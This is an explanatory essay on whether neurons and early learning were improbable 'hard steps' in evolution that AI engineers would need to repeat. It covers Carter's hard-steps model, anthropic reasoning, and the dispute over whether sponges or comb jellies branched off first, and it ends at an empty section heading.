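# Were neurons, brains and learning hard steps in evolution that AI engineers must repeat?

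## The question, and the biology and computing needed to follow it

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and for most of that time nothing living on it had a nerve cell. Bacteria probably existed by 3.5 billion years ago. Animals appeared much later, roughly 600 million years ago, and neurons, the signalling cells that make up brains, appeared with them or not long after. All intelligent animals alive today, including crows, octopuses and humans, inherited neurons and some simple ways of learning from ancestors that lived around that time. The delay matters to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) because it could mean that neurons, or something neurons do, were extremely unlikely to evolve, in which case engineers might still have a very difficult discovery ahead of them. But neurons could also have evolved late for another reason, for example because nerves are of little use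 without a large body and large bodies came late.

The worry bears on a well-known argument for optimism about AI, which is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument premise by premise.

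Chalmers also said that one could resist it by holding that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) considered what that luck could have been. Our existence doesn't rule it out, since any observers would find neurons in their past however improbable neurons were. They thought that lucky geology or a lack of meteor impacts would probably not matter to AI designers. They were less ready to dismiss the possibility that early neurons involved some hidden and extraordinary difficulty of design.

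### What a hard step is

A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than its planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983, and his 2007 paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* explains it with dice. Rolling two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average. This is easy for a player with hundreds of throws, but it is a hard step for a player with time for only a dozen, who has about one chance in four of doing it.

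The arithmetic for planets is similar. If a step happens at random at a rate λ per year, its typical waiting time is τ = 1/λ. When τ is much longer than the habitable period T, the chance that the step happens is close to T/τ. If T is 6 billion years, Carter's figure for the Earth, about one planet in ten gets past a step with a typical wait of 60 billion years. If two such steps have to happen in order, about one planet in two hundred gets past both.

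In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published lists of candidates and found five favourites: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, many-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*. Neurons are not among them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that neurons were not a hard step. They evolved soon enough after animals that such a coarse list could easily combine the two. Mills and colleagues also doubt that any of the five was hard. They propose that the Earth's surface was unfit for complex life until late, and that evolution then moved about as fast as conditions allowed. They present this as a testable rival to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

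### Neurons, synapses and action potentials

A neuron is a cell that passes signals quickly to particular other cells. Like most cells, it pumps charged atoms (ions) across its outer membrane, which maintains a voltage between inside and outside. In a resting neuron, the inside is typically about 70 thousandths of a volt more negative than the outside. Signals from other cells push that voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, positive ions rush in and the voltage shoots up. Other channels then bring it back down, and the whole swing takes a few thousandths of a second at most. Biologists call this swing an action potential, or spike. Each spike triggers another in the next patch of membrane, so the signal travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon, without fading. A stronger input generally makes a neuron fire more often but barely changes the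 size of each spike.

The axon ends at a synapse, a junction with another cell. In the most common kind, the chemical synapse, an arriving spike makes the neuron release packets of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the other cell. This raises that cell's voltage if the synapse is excitatory, or holds it down if the synapse is inhibitory. In an electrical synapse, current flows directly between the cells through connecting channels. The strength of a synapse is how much one spike affects the next cell, and experience can change it. Much of the research on how brains learn is about these changes. The weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, are a simplified version of synaptic strengths.

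Most of this machinery existed before neurons did. Voltage-sensitive ion channels are older than animals, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, and the apparatus that releases neurotransmitter developed from an older system that cells use to secrete substances. Behaviour is also possible without neurons. *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function* points out that single-celled paramecia navigate and sponges contract, though neither has neurons. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, describes the neuron as a product of specialisation. On this account, ordinary cells in the earliest animals coordinated the body among themselves, then some cells took this on as their main job, and later those cells joined into tissues and organs. All of this makes the neuron seem easier to evolve, though it could still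 have been improbable for these common parts to come together.

### The animal family tree

Biologists sort living animals into five groups. Sponges stay in one place, filter food from the water, and have no neurons or muscles. Placozoans, which are tiny, flat marine animals, have no neurons either. Ctenophores, or comb jellies, are gelatinous predators with a nerve net, a nervous system spread through the body with no central brain. Cnidarians (jellyfish, sea anemones, corals and hydras) mostly have nerve nets too. Bilaterians, which have a left and a right side, include insects, snails, octopuses, worms and vertebrates, and almost all animals with brains belong to this group.

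Cnidarians are the closest relatives of bilaterians. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* recounts nearly two decades of argument over whether sponges or comb jellies split off from other animals first. The answer bears on whether neurons evolved once or twice. There is less doubt about the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which are both bilaterians. It was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe its nervous system as extremely primitive.

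Dates for the first animals vary a good deal. The oldest certain animal fossils are about 574 million years old, but *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* also cites fatty molecules in older rocks, apparently from sponges, which would put animals at least 75 million years earlier. Molecular clocks, which work out ages from the genetic differences between living species, do not settle the matter. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, arrived at an origin early in the Ediacaran, the geological period before the Cambrian. *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* gives their average estimate as 613 to 593 million years ago. Other clocks reach back to 700 million years or more. The Cambrian itself, when a great variety of animals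 first shows up in the fossil record, began about 539 million years ago. Early nervous systems probably date from shortly before it. (Moravec's chart from the 1970s has the neuron at a billion years, which now looks too old.)

The spread in these dates matters little for judging how hard neurons were to evolve. On any of the dates, life had existed for more than two and a half billion years before the first neuron, and most of that time passed before there were animals. The first neurons appeared after the first animals by perhaps tens of millions of years on the late dates and a couple of hundred million on the early ones.

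### Kinds of learning, and the problem of credit

A snail pulls in a tentacle when something touches it, but after many harmless touches the snail more or less stops reacting. This is habituation, in which the response to a repeated harmless stimulus declines for reasons other than fatigue. A common check for fatigue is whether a different stimulus brings the response back. A pathway that weakens with use is enough to produce habituation.

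Associative learning is learning that one event predicts another, or that an action has a consequence. A fly exposed to a smell just before an electric shock will later avoid that smell. A weakening pathway is not enough for this, because the fly has to register that the smell and the shock went together, and often which came first.

Learning from reward overlaps with this. The animal does more of what has led to good outcomes and less of what has not, so it needs some internal measure of how good an outcome was. A reward gives the animal fairly limited information, because it reflects how well things went but not what the animal should have done instead.

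Credit assignment is the task of working out which of many internal connections or earlier actions should be changed after a good or bad result. Suppose a crab turns left at a rock, waves a claw, flips over a shell and finds a worm. Flipping the shell mattered, turning left probably did too, and the wave was irrelevant, but nothing about the worm shows which actions led to it. The problem is worse inside the crab, because a great many synapses were active in those few seconds and only some of them should change. Repetition can eventually solve the problem, because over enough days the crab will wave its claw and find nothing, and the false connection will fade. But this is slow, and it gets slower as the number of actions and synapses to consider grows. Much of the difference between a weak learning method and a strong one is how far it improves on plain repetition.

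### Substrate and learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system's later behaviour based on its experience, and it can be described without naming the material that runs it. A very simple one keeps a number for how much food to expect after a certain smell. Each time the smell occurs, it moves the number halfway towards the amount of food that came. If one unit of food comes every time, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. If the food stops, the expectation halves each time the smell occurs. A clerk could run this with pencil and paper, and a computer could run it in one cell of memory. A synapse could do something close to it by adding and removing receptors. The pencil marks, the memory cell and the synapse are substrates, meaning the physical machinery that carries out a computation.

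Moravec gave a real example, from vision rather than learning. Layers of neurons near the retina sharpen an image by, in effect, subtracting from each point the average brightness of its surroundings. His computer, a PDP-10 (the standard machine for AI research at the time), took at least 160 seconds to do the same subtraction on a picture of a million points. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 operations of that size every second, so the computer could carry out the same procedure as the neurons, only 1.6 million times slower.

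The distinction is not always so clear, because a physical property sometimes does part of the computing. Suppose a synapse should grow stronger if a reward arrives within a few seconds of its being active. In a living cell, a chemical that builds up with activity and then breaks down can track the time, and whatever remains when the reward arrives marks the synapse as eligible for strengthening. A wiring diagram would not show this, because it depends on how fast the molecule breaks down. A programmer who wanted the same behaviour would have to write it into the program, as a number that shrinks at each time step.

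That suggests a rough test. A feature of an animal is part of the algorithm if a programmer must include it to get the same learning, even if it is chemical in the animal, and otherwise it is substrate. Applying the test takes experiments, and those on neurons are incomplete. Shulman and Bostrom noted that computer models of single neurons predict the behavior of real ones impressively well, but allowed that the models might be missing something relevant.

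### Three questions for each invention

Neurons are one of several old evolutionary innovations that might be obstacles to building AI. Central brains and learning from reward are others, and the same questions apply to each.

- Did it arise more than once?
- What does it compute, if anything? It may be a learning algorithm, or only hardware that runs one.
- Do engineers already have it, or an equivalent, or a way round it?

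The outlook for AI is really bad only if the trait evolved only once, the computation it performs matters, and nothing in software does the same job.

The number of times a trait originated is the hardest evidence to interpret. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is good evidence that a trait is not wildly improbable. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times. A trait inherited from a common ancestor (homology) counts as one origin, however many species share it. But a single known origin does not show that a trait was improbable. As Mills and colleagues explain, the first lineage to evolve it may have left no room for others to do so, or other lineages may have evolved it and died out. Their best example is the capture of a photosynthetic bacterium by a larger cell, which gave plants their chloroplasts. Many biologists thought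 this had happened only once, more than a billion years ago. They then learned that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species, and if those had died out, the second capture would be unknown.

Asking what a biological invention computes can make it much less mysterious. For example, insulation that speeds up signals in a nerve fibre may be a major biological advance and still leave the learning rule unchanged.

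Some ways of avoiding an evolutionary step are trivial. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, although Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large part of natural selection may have gone into developing them. Other ways are debatable. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imagined sceptic about flying machines objects that birds took billions of generations to evolve, and that engineers might have to breed aircraft in the same way, through repeated crashes. Moravec thought that enough engine power makes up for a great deal of missing finesse in flight, and he expected computing power to do the same for AI.

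## Why our existence cannot show that neurons were easy to evolve

Moravec's comparison with flight overlooks a difference in the evidence. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, so it was evidently not very hard to evolve. Human-level intelligence evolved once, and we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the optimists must also assume that if evolution produced human intelligence, it was not especially hard for evolution to do so. They spend most of their paper on whether this assumption is justified.

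They compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements runs from the most primitive nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with something like us. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, there is no smooth path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces anything like us. Visiting other planets would soon show which scenario was true. It is harder to tell from our own ancestry alone, because in both scenarios every civilisation comes from a lineage that evolved intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where everything needed to produce them has already happened. If intelligence needs neurons, the bias also applies when we use our existence to judge how easily neurons evolve.

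### Two ways to reason from the fact that we exist

Whether our existence is any evidence that neurons were easy to evolve depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

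Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads everybody has a low number, but after tails only one person in a hundred does, so seeing a low number raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you see your number, and seeing a low number brings the odds back to even.

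Suppose that neurons evolve either on nearly every planet with animals or on one in a million. Under self-sampling, with civilisations as the reference class, all observers find neurons in their past either way, so our existence doesn't change the odds. Bat sonar is different because civilisations can do without it. If it evolves on either all planets with animals or 1% of them, seeing it on Earth favours "all" by 100 to 1. Under self-indication, there would be about a million times as many observers like us if neurons were easy to evolve, so our existence shifts the odds towards "easy" by about a million to one and shows, or very nearly shows, that they were.

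Our planet's age and the absence of visible neighbours weaken the self-indication result slightly, because few observers would see both if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere. But self-indication still gives Hard Intelligence a negligible probability, almost regardless of the biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times likelier, a believer in self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Under the same assumption, anyone who starts out thinking it even slightly possible that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Defenders of self-indication accept these results. For anyone who thinks a question about evolution should be settled by evidence about evolution, self-sampling is the more useful starting point, and the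 claim in this section's title assumes it.

### What octopuses, crows and elephants can rule out

Under self-sampling, convergent evolution is informative because our existence doesn't require other lineages to become clever. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and pass the mirror test. Our line split from the elephants' about 100 million years ago, from the crows' about 300 million years ago, and from the octopuses' much earlier.

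So evolution got from a wormlike ancestor to complex learning and tool use more than once. That is good evidence against any hard step between the first nervous systems and these abilities, but weaker evidence against hard steps between these abilities and human intelligence. Octopus and crow brains might run algorithms that work well up to a point but can't be extended, just as chess programs beat people at chess but are no use for other tasks. We also have no second example of human-level intelligence, although humans may have taken the niche before anything else could.

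*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, puts a hard step in that last gap. Its author conjectures that the search for a generally intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length, and that evolution succeeded by luck when a "hard" module appeared in some chimp-like ancestor. Ordinary selection then improved the easier parts around it. On this view, engineers would have to copy the hard module from the brain. The author admits to handwaving, and a commenter raised what seems a strong objection, that engineers need any program that works, not the shortest one.

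None of the animal evidence reaches back past the common ancestor, which already had a nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom make the exception explicitly. Nervous systems, they write, "evolved only once in Earth's history" and so might have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. They don't claim that this is likely. (Work on comb jellies has since made the single origin itself a matter of dispute.)

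Their comparison with eyes shows that a trait with many origins could still have depended on luck. Human, octopus and fruit-fly eyes differ greatly in anatomy, but all detect light with proteins called opsins, and their development depends on shared regulatory genes such as *PAX6*. The common ancestor already had both. If opsins had been extremely unlikely to evolve, we could not tell that from the dozens of times eyes evolved later. Similarly, some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism in the ancestor of humans and octopuses may have made large brains possible later. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* leaves open, as one of three readings of animal intelligence, that the ancestor's brain architecture was unusually easy to extend and that we observe it because our existence depended on it.

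### Why the dates settle so little

If neurons had been very hard, one might expect to find a very long wait before them. Carter's model explains why this is wrong.

Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order within a habitable period T, and that step i happens at a constant rate rᵢ per year once the previous step is done. For a hard step the chance in any given year is tiny and stays about the same throughout, so any particular set of dates has a probability of about r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. Adding up all the sets of dates that come in the right order gives the chance of finishing in time:

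P ≈ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) × Tⁿ / n!

The rates multiply the probability of every set of dates by the same amount, so they determine how many planets succeed but don't affect when the steps happen on the successful ones. On those planets, the dates of the n steps fall like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The average gap between consecutive steps is T/(n + 1), as is the average time between the last step and the end of the period.

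On planets that complete five hard steps within a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years, so the steps occur on average 0.92, 1.83, 2.75, 3.67 and 4.58 billion years in. If each step has a typical wait of 55 billion years, about one planet in 12 million completes all five. Making one step a thousand times harder would reduce this to about one planet in 12 billion, but the steps would have the same average dates on the planets that succeed.

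*Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), gives an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who pick all five within the hour. A successful run might have times of about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hardest locks take similar times, all clearly longer than the two easy ones. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in the runs we hear about.

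The model provides more information about how many hard steps there were. The time left for life on Earth should be similar to the gap between steps, and the Sun will make the planet too hot in only about a billion years. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, just 21% of planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. Much larger numbers of steps are therefore unlikely, and Watson's (2008) best guess was four. The model also makes it improbable that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But it doesn't identify the steps. Neurons appeared roughly 3.9 billion years after the Earth formed, which is consistent with the fourth date in the example because individual dates can vary by up to about a billion years, but the first animals fit that date equally well.

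The short time between the first animals and the first neurons is more useful evidence. If neurons were one of five hard steps and needed animals first, the average gap would be 0.92 billion years. It would be 200 million years or less in about 17% of successful histories, and 50 million or less in about 4 or 5%. An easy step would often be that quick. If easy steps typically take 100 million years and neurons appeared 100 million years after the first animals, the gap favours an easy step over a hard one by about four to one. Someone who started out favouring a hard step by a hundred to one would still think neurons were probably hard to evolve. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because no fossil directly dates the first neuron.

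Catastrophes could weaken the evidence further. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to planets where disasters can wipe out a new form of life. A fragile lineage then has to reach a more resilient state before the next disaster, so in the histories that succeed, several hard steps come close together. If early animals without neurons were fragile, a short gap would be less surprising even for a hard step. But there is little reason to think they were, since sponges have no neurons and still survive today.

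### How much a second origin would tell us

The date when neurons evolved is weak evidence of how hard they were to evolve, because any hard step that we needed will appear in our past at a plausible time. A second origin of neurons would be much better evidence that they were easy to evolve, because our existence didn't require one. But biologists have to infer a second origin from living animals, and an argument that only somewhat favours two origins changes the odds less than one might think.

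Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a second origin is 0.3 if neurons are easy to evolve and one in a million if they are hard. Biologists then find evidence that is three times as likely if neurons originated twice as if they originated once. If neurons are easy to evolve, this evidence is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 times as likely as it would be with a single origin. If they are hard, a second origin is so improbable that the figure is almost exactly 1. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds that neurons are easy to evolve by only 1.6, which raises a probability of 50% to about 62%.

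If the evidence favours two origins by 100 to 1, the same sum gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1 = 30.7. That multiplies the odds that neurons are easy by about 31, which takes the person who began at 50% to 97%. Complete certainty about two origins would multiply the odds by 300,000. A single origin has a probability of 0.7 if neurons are easy and nearly 1 if they are hard, so proof of one would favour "hard" by only 1.4 to 1.

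The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if each origin has to repeat the difficult part. If the difficult part was evolving something both lineages inherited, as with opsins in eyes, a second origin could be likely even though the whole process was hard. Two origins would then be evidence that the later stage was not hard, but they would not show whether the shared inheritance was easy to evolve.

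### Oxygen instead of luck

In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues dispute Carter's starting point, which was that he could think of no reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve. They reply that geologists know of many possible reasons, and their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Judging by the altitude of the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, so the Earth has been habitable for them for only about the last 9% of its history. Humans may have evolved late because there was too little oxygen for them to live here much earlier.

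The argument works less well for neurons. Researchers estimate from the needs of living animals that early animals could have survived on 0.1 to 1% of today's oxygen, although Mills and colleagues call the true limit for the origin of animals essentially unknown. Some reconstructions show the air passing that level hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. Others put it at about the time animals appeared, in which case low oxygen could explain most of the delay. Low oxygen might also have kept bodies small, and a very small body has little need for nerves. In one experiment, clusters of yeast cells grew larger with no oxygen or with 72% of the present level, but stayed near their original size at 27%. Mills and colleagues doubt how far this applies to animals, because their ancestors probably had beating hairs that could move water and oxygen through a colony.

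Even if we could fully explain the delay, the selection effect would remain. Mills and colleagues say that a newly permissive environment explains when an innovation happened, not how. Perhaps every planet with enough oxygen gets animals, and one in a million of those planets gets neurons. All observers would then live on the planets with neurons, and would find that neurons had evolved shortly after conditions allowed. Removing Carter's timing puzzle takes away one reason to believe in hard steps, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that neurons in particular were easy to evolve.

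They are more persuasive on why a single known origin proves little. To show how easily lineages vanish, they cite the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who found in 2006 that innovations known from only one lineage tend to be older than those that evolved repeatedly. He also looked at lineages with a fossil record that had independently evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, and found that 50 to 75% had five or fewer species. Groups that small die out easily. Animals with nerves could also have eaten or outcompeted anything that was just starting to develop them. Second origins would then be rare even if neurons were easy to evolve. If the 0.3 in the example were 0.05, proof of a single origin would be almost no evidence either way, while evidence favouring two origins by 100 to 1 would still shift the odds by a factor of about six.

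In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each major change might have waited for the right environment, but he objects that this doesn't explain the overall pattern: the big changes are roughly evenly spaced, the time left for life on Earth is about as long as the gaps between them, and the sky looks empty. The spacing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because there are so few steps and people choose which ones to list. Mills and colleagues propose looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other planets, which should be common if they are right. That would be a good test of their account of oxygen, but it wouldn't test whether neurons evolve easily, since a planet with only sponges, which have no neurons, could have the same air as a planet with crows.

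### Nervous systems that lead nowhere

Hanson distinguishes steps that evolution can keep trying until it succeeds from "try-once" steps, where a system settles permanently into a state that has only some chance of being the right one. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible try-once step in a footnote. Some early nervous systems may be better suited than others to evolving into large brains, but whichever kind appears first spreads through the available niches and keeps later kinds out.

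Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly wherever there are animals, but only one design in a million can grow into a brain like ours. On nearly all planets with animals, a poor design takes over and the animals stay simple forever. On the rare planet with a good design, evolution proceeds on a normal schedule. We couldn't detect this rarity with Carter's model, because it would have caused no long wait. We couldn't detect it from the cleverness of octopuses and crows either, since they inherited the same good design that we did. A second origin of neurons would be evidence against this scenario only if the second kind could also support large brains.

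This version of the worry is probably the most awkward for biologists, but it is less awkward for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom allow that AI research could also get stuck in a dead end, but add that people are better than evolution at dropping one approach and trying another. A mediocre design in a laboratory doesn't wipe out the alternatives, although it may well draw funding away from them.

How much this matters also depends on when evolution made the discoveries that are useful for AI. Shulman and Bostrom cite two opposing views. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2008 that the key insights for AI are in the structure of nervous systems, so engineers can ignore most of the earlier history and would need far less computing power to repeat the relevant part. Eric Baum argued in *What is Thought?* (2004) that some of the relevant developments came earlier,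 because the organisation of the genome already gave evolution a good way of representing the designs it was searching through. If Legg is right, the relevant history starts with the origin of neurons, which is also where the evidence from convergence ends. If Baum is right, some of the luck could be older than neurons, and even two separate origins of neurons would not rule it out, because both lineages would have inherited the same well-organised genome. In his slides, Shulman partly answers Baum by suggesting that early hard steps seem less relevant to AI design. Engineers don't need to invent many-celled bodies to build a computer, and they can still dissect nervous systems, unlike most of what evolution did in the Precambrian.

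## Whether neurons evolved once or twice

Biologists already had a reason to doubt that nervous systems evolved only once when Shulman and Bostrom made that claim in 2012. In 2008, the evolutionary biologist Casey Dunn and his colleagues had compared 150 genes across 77 species and concluded that comb jellies, not sponges, were the first lineage to split off from the other animals. Because comb jellies have neurons and sponges don't, this conclusion was hard to reconcile with the older view that neurons evolved once, after sponges had split off.

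Accounts of the dispute often merge the question of which lineage branched off first with the question of whether comb-jelly neurons are homologous to ours, meaning that both descend from neurons in a common ancestor. Only homology bears directly on how hard neurons were to evolve, and the branching order is weaker evidence about homology than it may seem.

### Four possible histories

Neurons could be homologous or not under either branching order. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence from chromosomes that placozoans, tiny flat animals without neurons, are the closest relatives of cnidarians. If so, placozoans presumably lost neurons that their ancestors had. If their ancestors never had neurons, cnidarians and bilaterians must have evolved them separately, which would add another origin.

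| First to branch off | Are comb-jelly neurons homologous to ours? | Gains of neurons | Losses of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponges | Yes | One, after sponges branched off | One, in placozoans |
| Sponges | No | Two, in comb jellies and in our own line | One, in placozoans |
| Comb jellies | Yes | One, before the last common ancestor of living animals | Two, in sponges and in placozoans |
| Comb jellies | No | Two, in comb jellies and in our own line | One, in placozoans |

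Biologists usually prefer the history with the fewest changes. If sponges branched off first, a single origin takes two changes and a double origin takes three. If comb jellies did, both take three. (A double origin needs one change fewer if placozoans branched off before our own line evolved neurons.)

To break the tie, one has to decide how much easier it is to lose neurons than to evolve them. Losing them is surely easier, and Schultz and colleagues note that gene loss is common throughout animal evolution. But how much easier depends on how hard neurons are to evolve, which is the original question. Someone who thinks neurons were a hard step will conclude that sponges lost theirs, while someone who thinks they were easy can accept two origins. So proof that comb jellies branched off first would not settle whether neurons are homologous. Nor would proof that sponges did, since comb jellies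 could have branched off second and still evolved neurons independently.

### Why gene sequences have not settled the branching order

Scientific American reports that fewer than five million years may have passed between the first split among animal lineages and the next. Only genetic changes from that short window can show which lineage branched off first, and some 600 million years of later changes have obscured most of them. Dates from fossils and genes can't separate these early splits either. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* puts the last common ancestor of all living animals at 617 to 606 million years ago and that of living sponges at 615 to 601 million, so the ranges largely overlap.

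Most studies have compared gene sequences. A lineage whose genes have changed a great deal can look as if it branched off earlier than it did, and how well a study corrects for this depends on its statistical model. *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* (2015) warned that this effect may have made comb jellies appear to branch off too early. Whelan, Kocot and colleagues (2015) concluded that comb jellies branched off first in *Error, signal, and the placement of Ctenophora sister to all other animals*. Pisani, Pett and colleagues then reanalysed the genomic evidence in *Genomic data do not support comb jellies as the sister group* and concluded that sponges did.

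The disagreement went on for another decade. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, write that every new dataset could support either tree, depending on which species researchers included and how they modelled the data. Since equally competent researchers can get either answer from the same sequences, another such study is unlikely to persuade anyone.

### Fused and shuffled chromosomes

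Schultz and colleagues looked instead at which genes share a chromosome. Only about 1% of genes move to another chromosome every 40 million years, so a group of genes can stay together for a very long time. Occasionally, though, two chromosomes fuse, and rearrangements within the fused chromosome gradually mix their genes. If you put a pack of red cards on top of a pack of blue ones, you can separate them with a single cut, but not once you have shuffled them. Similarly, once the two sets of genes have mixed, they are extremely unlikely to return to separate chromosomes, so all the descendants carry the mixture.

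To tell which arrangement was original, the team mapped the chromosomes of three single-celled species whose lineages branched off before animals existed, including a choanoflagellate (the group closest to animals) and an amoeba called *Capsaspora*. They found seven pairs of gene groups in which the two groups sit on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in at least one of the single-celled species, but on the same chromosome in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians. In four pairs, the genes from the two groups are thoroughly mixed in all three of those kinds of animals. In the other three, they are mixed in cnidarians and bilaterians but not in sponges.

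If comb jellies branched off first, each fusion needs to have happened only once, in the ancestor of all the other animals. If sponges branched off first, either the same fusions happened twice or every one was exactly reversed in the comb jelly lineage. The team found no pair with the opposite pattern, in which sponges keep the original arrangement and comb jellies share the fusion with the other animals.

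The weakness is that after so much time the groups are small enough that they could have turned up by chance. They range from 5 to 29 genes and contain 291 of the 2,474 genes that Schultz and colleagues could match between animals and their single-celled relatives. To test whether chance could explain the groups, the team scrambled the positions of the genes in all the species and counted how often equally large groups appeared. No groups of eight or more genes appeared in ten million scrambles.

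Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, argues that this test makes the groups look more significant than they are. Adding a species whose chromosomes are a perfect copy of another's provides no new information. But scrambling the original and the copy independently makes a chance match across all the species much rarer, so the real groups look more significant. Copley tried this with a sea anemone, a sponge and a made-up duplicate of the anemone, and the chance matches shrank. Real sponges and cnidarians aren't duplicates, but their chromosomes are similar enough to cause the same problem.

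Copley preferred to leave the animals as they are and test whether the genes of each group cluster on one chromosome of the single-celled relative. Some groups pass easily. In one, 15 of 27 genes are on a single *Capsaspora* chromosome, where two or three would be expected by chance, and the odds against that are hundreds of millions to one. But a fusion is good evidence only if both of the groups that fused are real, and both pass Copley's preferred test in only three of the seven fusions.

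Those three pairs are also not the strongest evidence. Two are unmixed in sponges, so they could have separated again, and in glass sponges one of the two is mostly on separate chromosomes. The third pair is mixed, but it also shares a chromosome in *Capsaspora*, which Schultz and colleagues explain as a separate fusion. If that pair could fuse independently in *Capsaspora* and in animals, it could also have fused twice within animals. Copley gives a clearer example from two marine worms, in whose ancestors the same two groups fused and mixed independently.

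His objection weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. The remaining fusions still favour comb jellies, and none favours sponges. However, in one of the original team's own checks, scrambled data sometimes put comb jellies first and never sponges. The method itself may therefore be biased towards comb jellies, and the lack of support for sponges may mean less than it seems to. Scientific American reports that Schultz stands by the study.

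### The sponge-first paper and its retraction

On 13 November 2025, *Science* published what looked like the strongest case in years that sponges were the first group to branch off from all other animals. In *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, Steenwyk and King (2025) ran 785 tests on new data and ten published datasets. They cautiously supported the sponge hypothesis but said that the debate was far from settled, and people on both sides praised the paper's tone.

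Dunn liked the paper too, but he couldn't make sense of the analysis, so he began corresponding with Steenwyk and King to reproduce it. He and several colleagues found technical errors, and both authors asked the journal to withdraw the paper. *Retraction* (Thorp, 2026), the notice published in *Science* on 5 February, describes two faults. The data contained unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores. The analysis also collapsed some internal branching points in the trees, which the software did not handle properly.

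According to Scientific American, Dunn says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. That may well be right, but the analysis appeared in an online letter to the journal, and Dunn has been a leading figure on the comb-jelly side since 2008. The retraction removes a recent argument for sponges, but it supports comb jellies only if the corrected result holds up. Judging by the history of these datasets, somebody will probably find a reasonable model that favors sponges.

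A week after the retraction, Spang and Pisani wrote that the only certain thing about the debate was that it was "far from closed". (Pisani is not neutral either, having led the 2015 reanalysis that favoured sponges.) Yet Quanta Magazine's *Ctenophores Aren’t Just Beautiful. They’re Biological Wonders* (September 2026) presents it as fact that comb jellies split off from the rest of the animals around 700 million years ago. Comb jellies do now seem more likely than sponges to have split off first, mainly because of the chromosome evidence. But this conclusion is tentative, because Copley notes that, very broadly, the more complex models of gene sequences have tended to favour sponges.

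### How different comb-jelly neurons are

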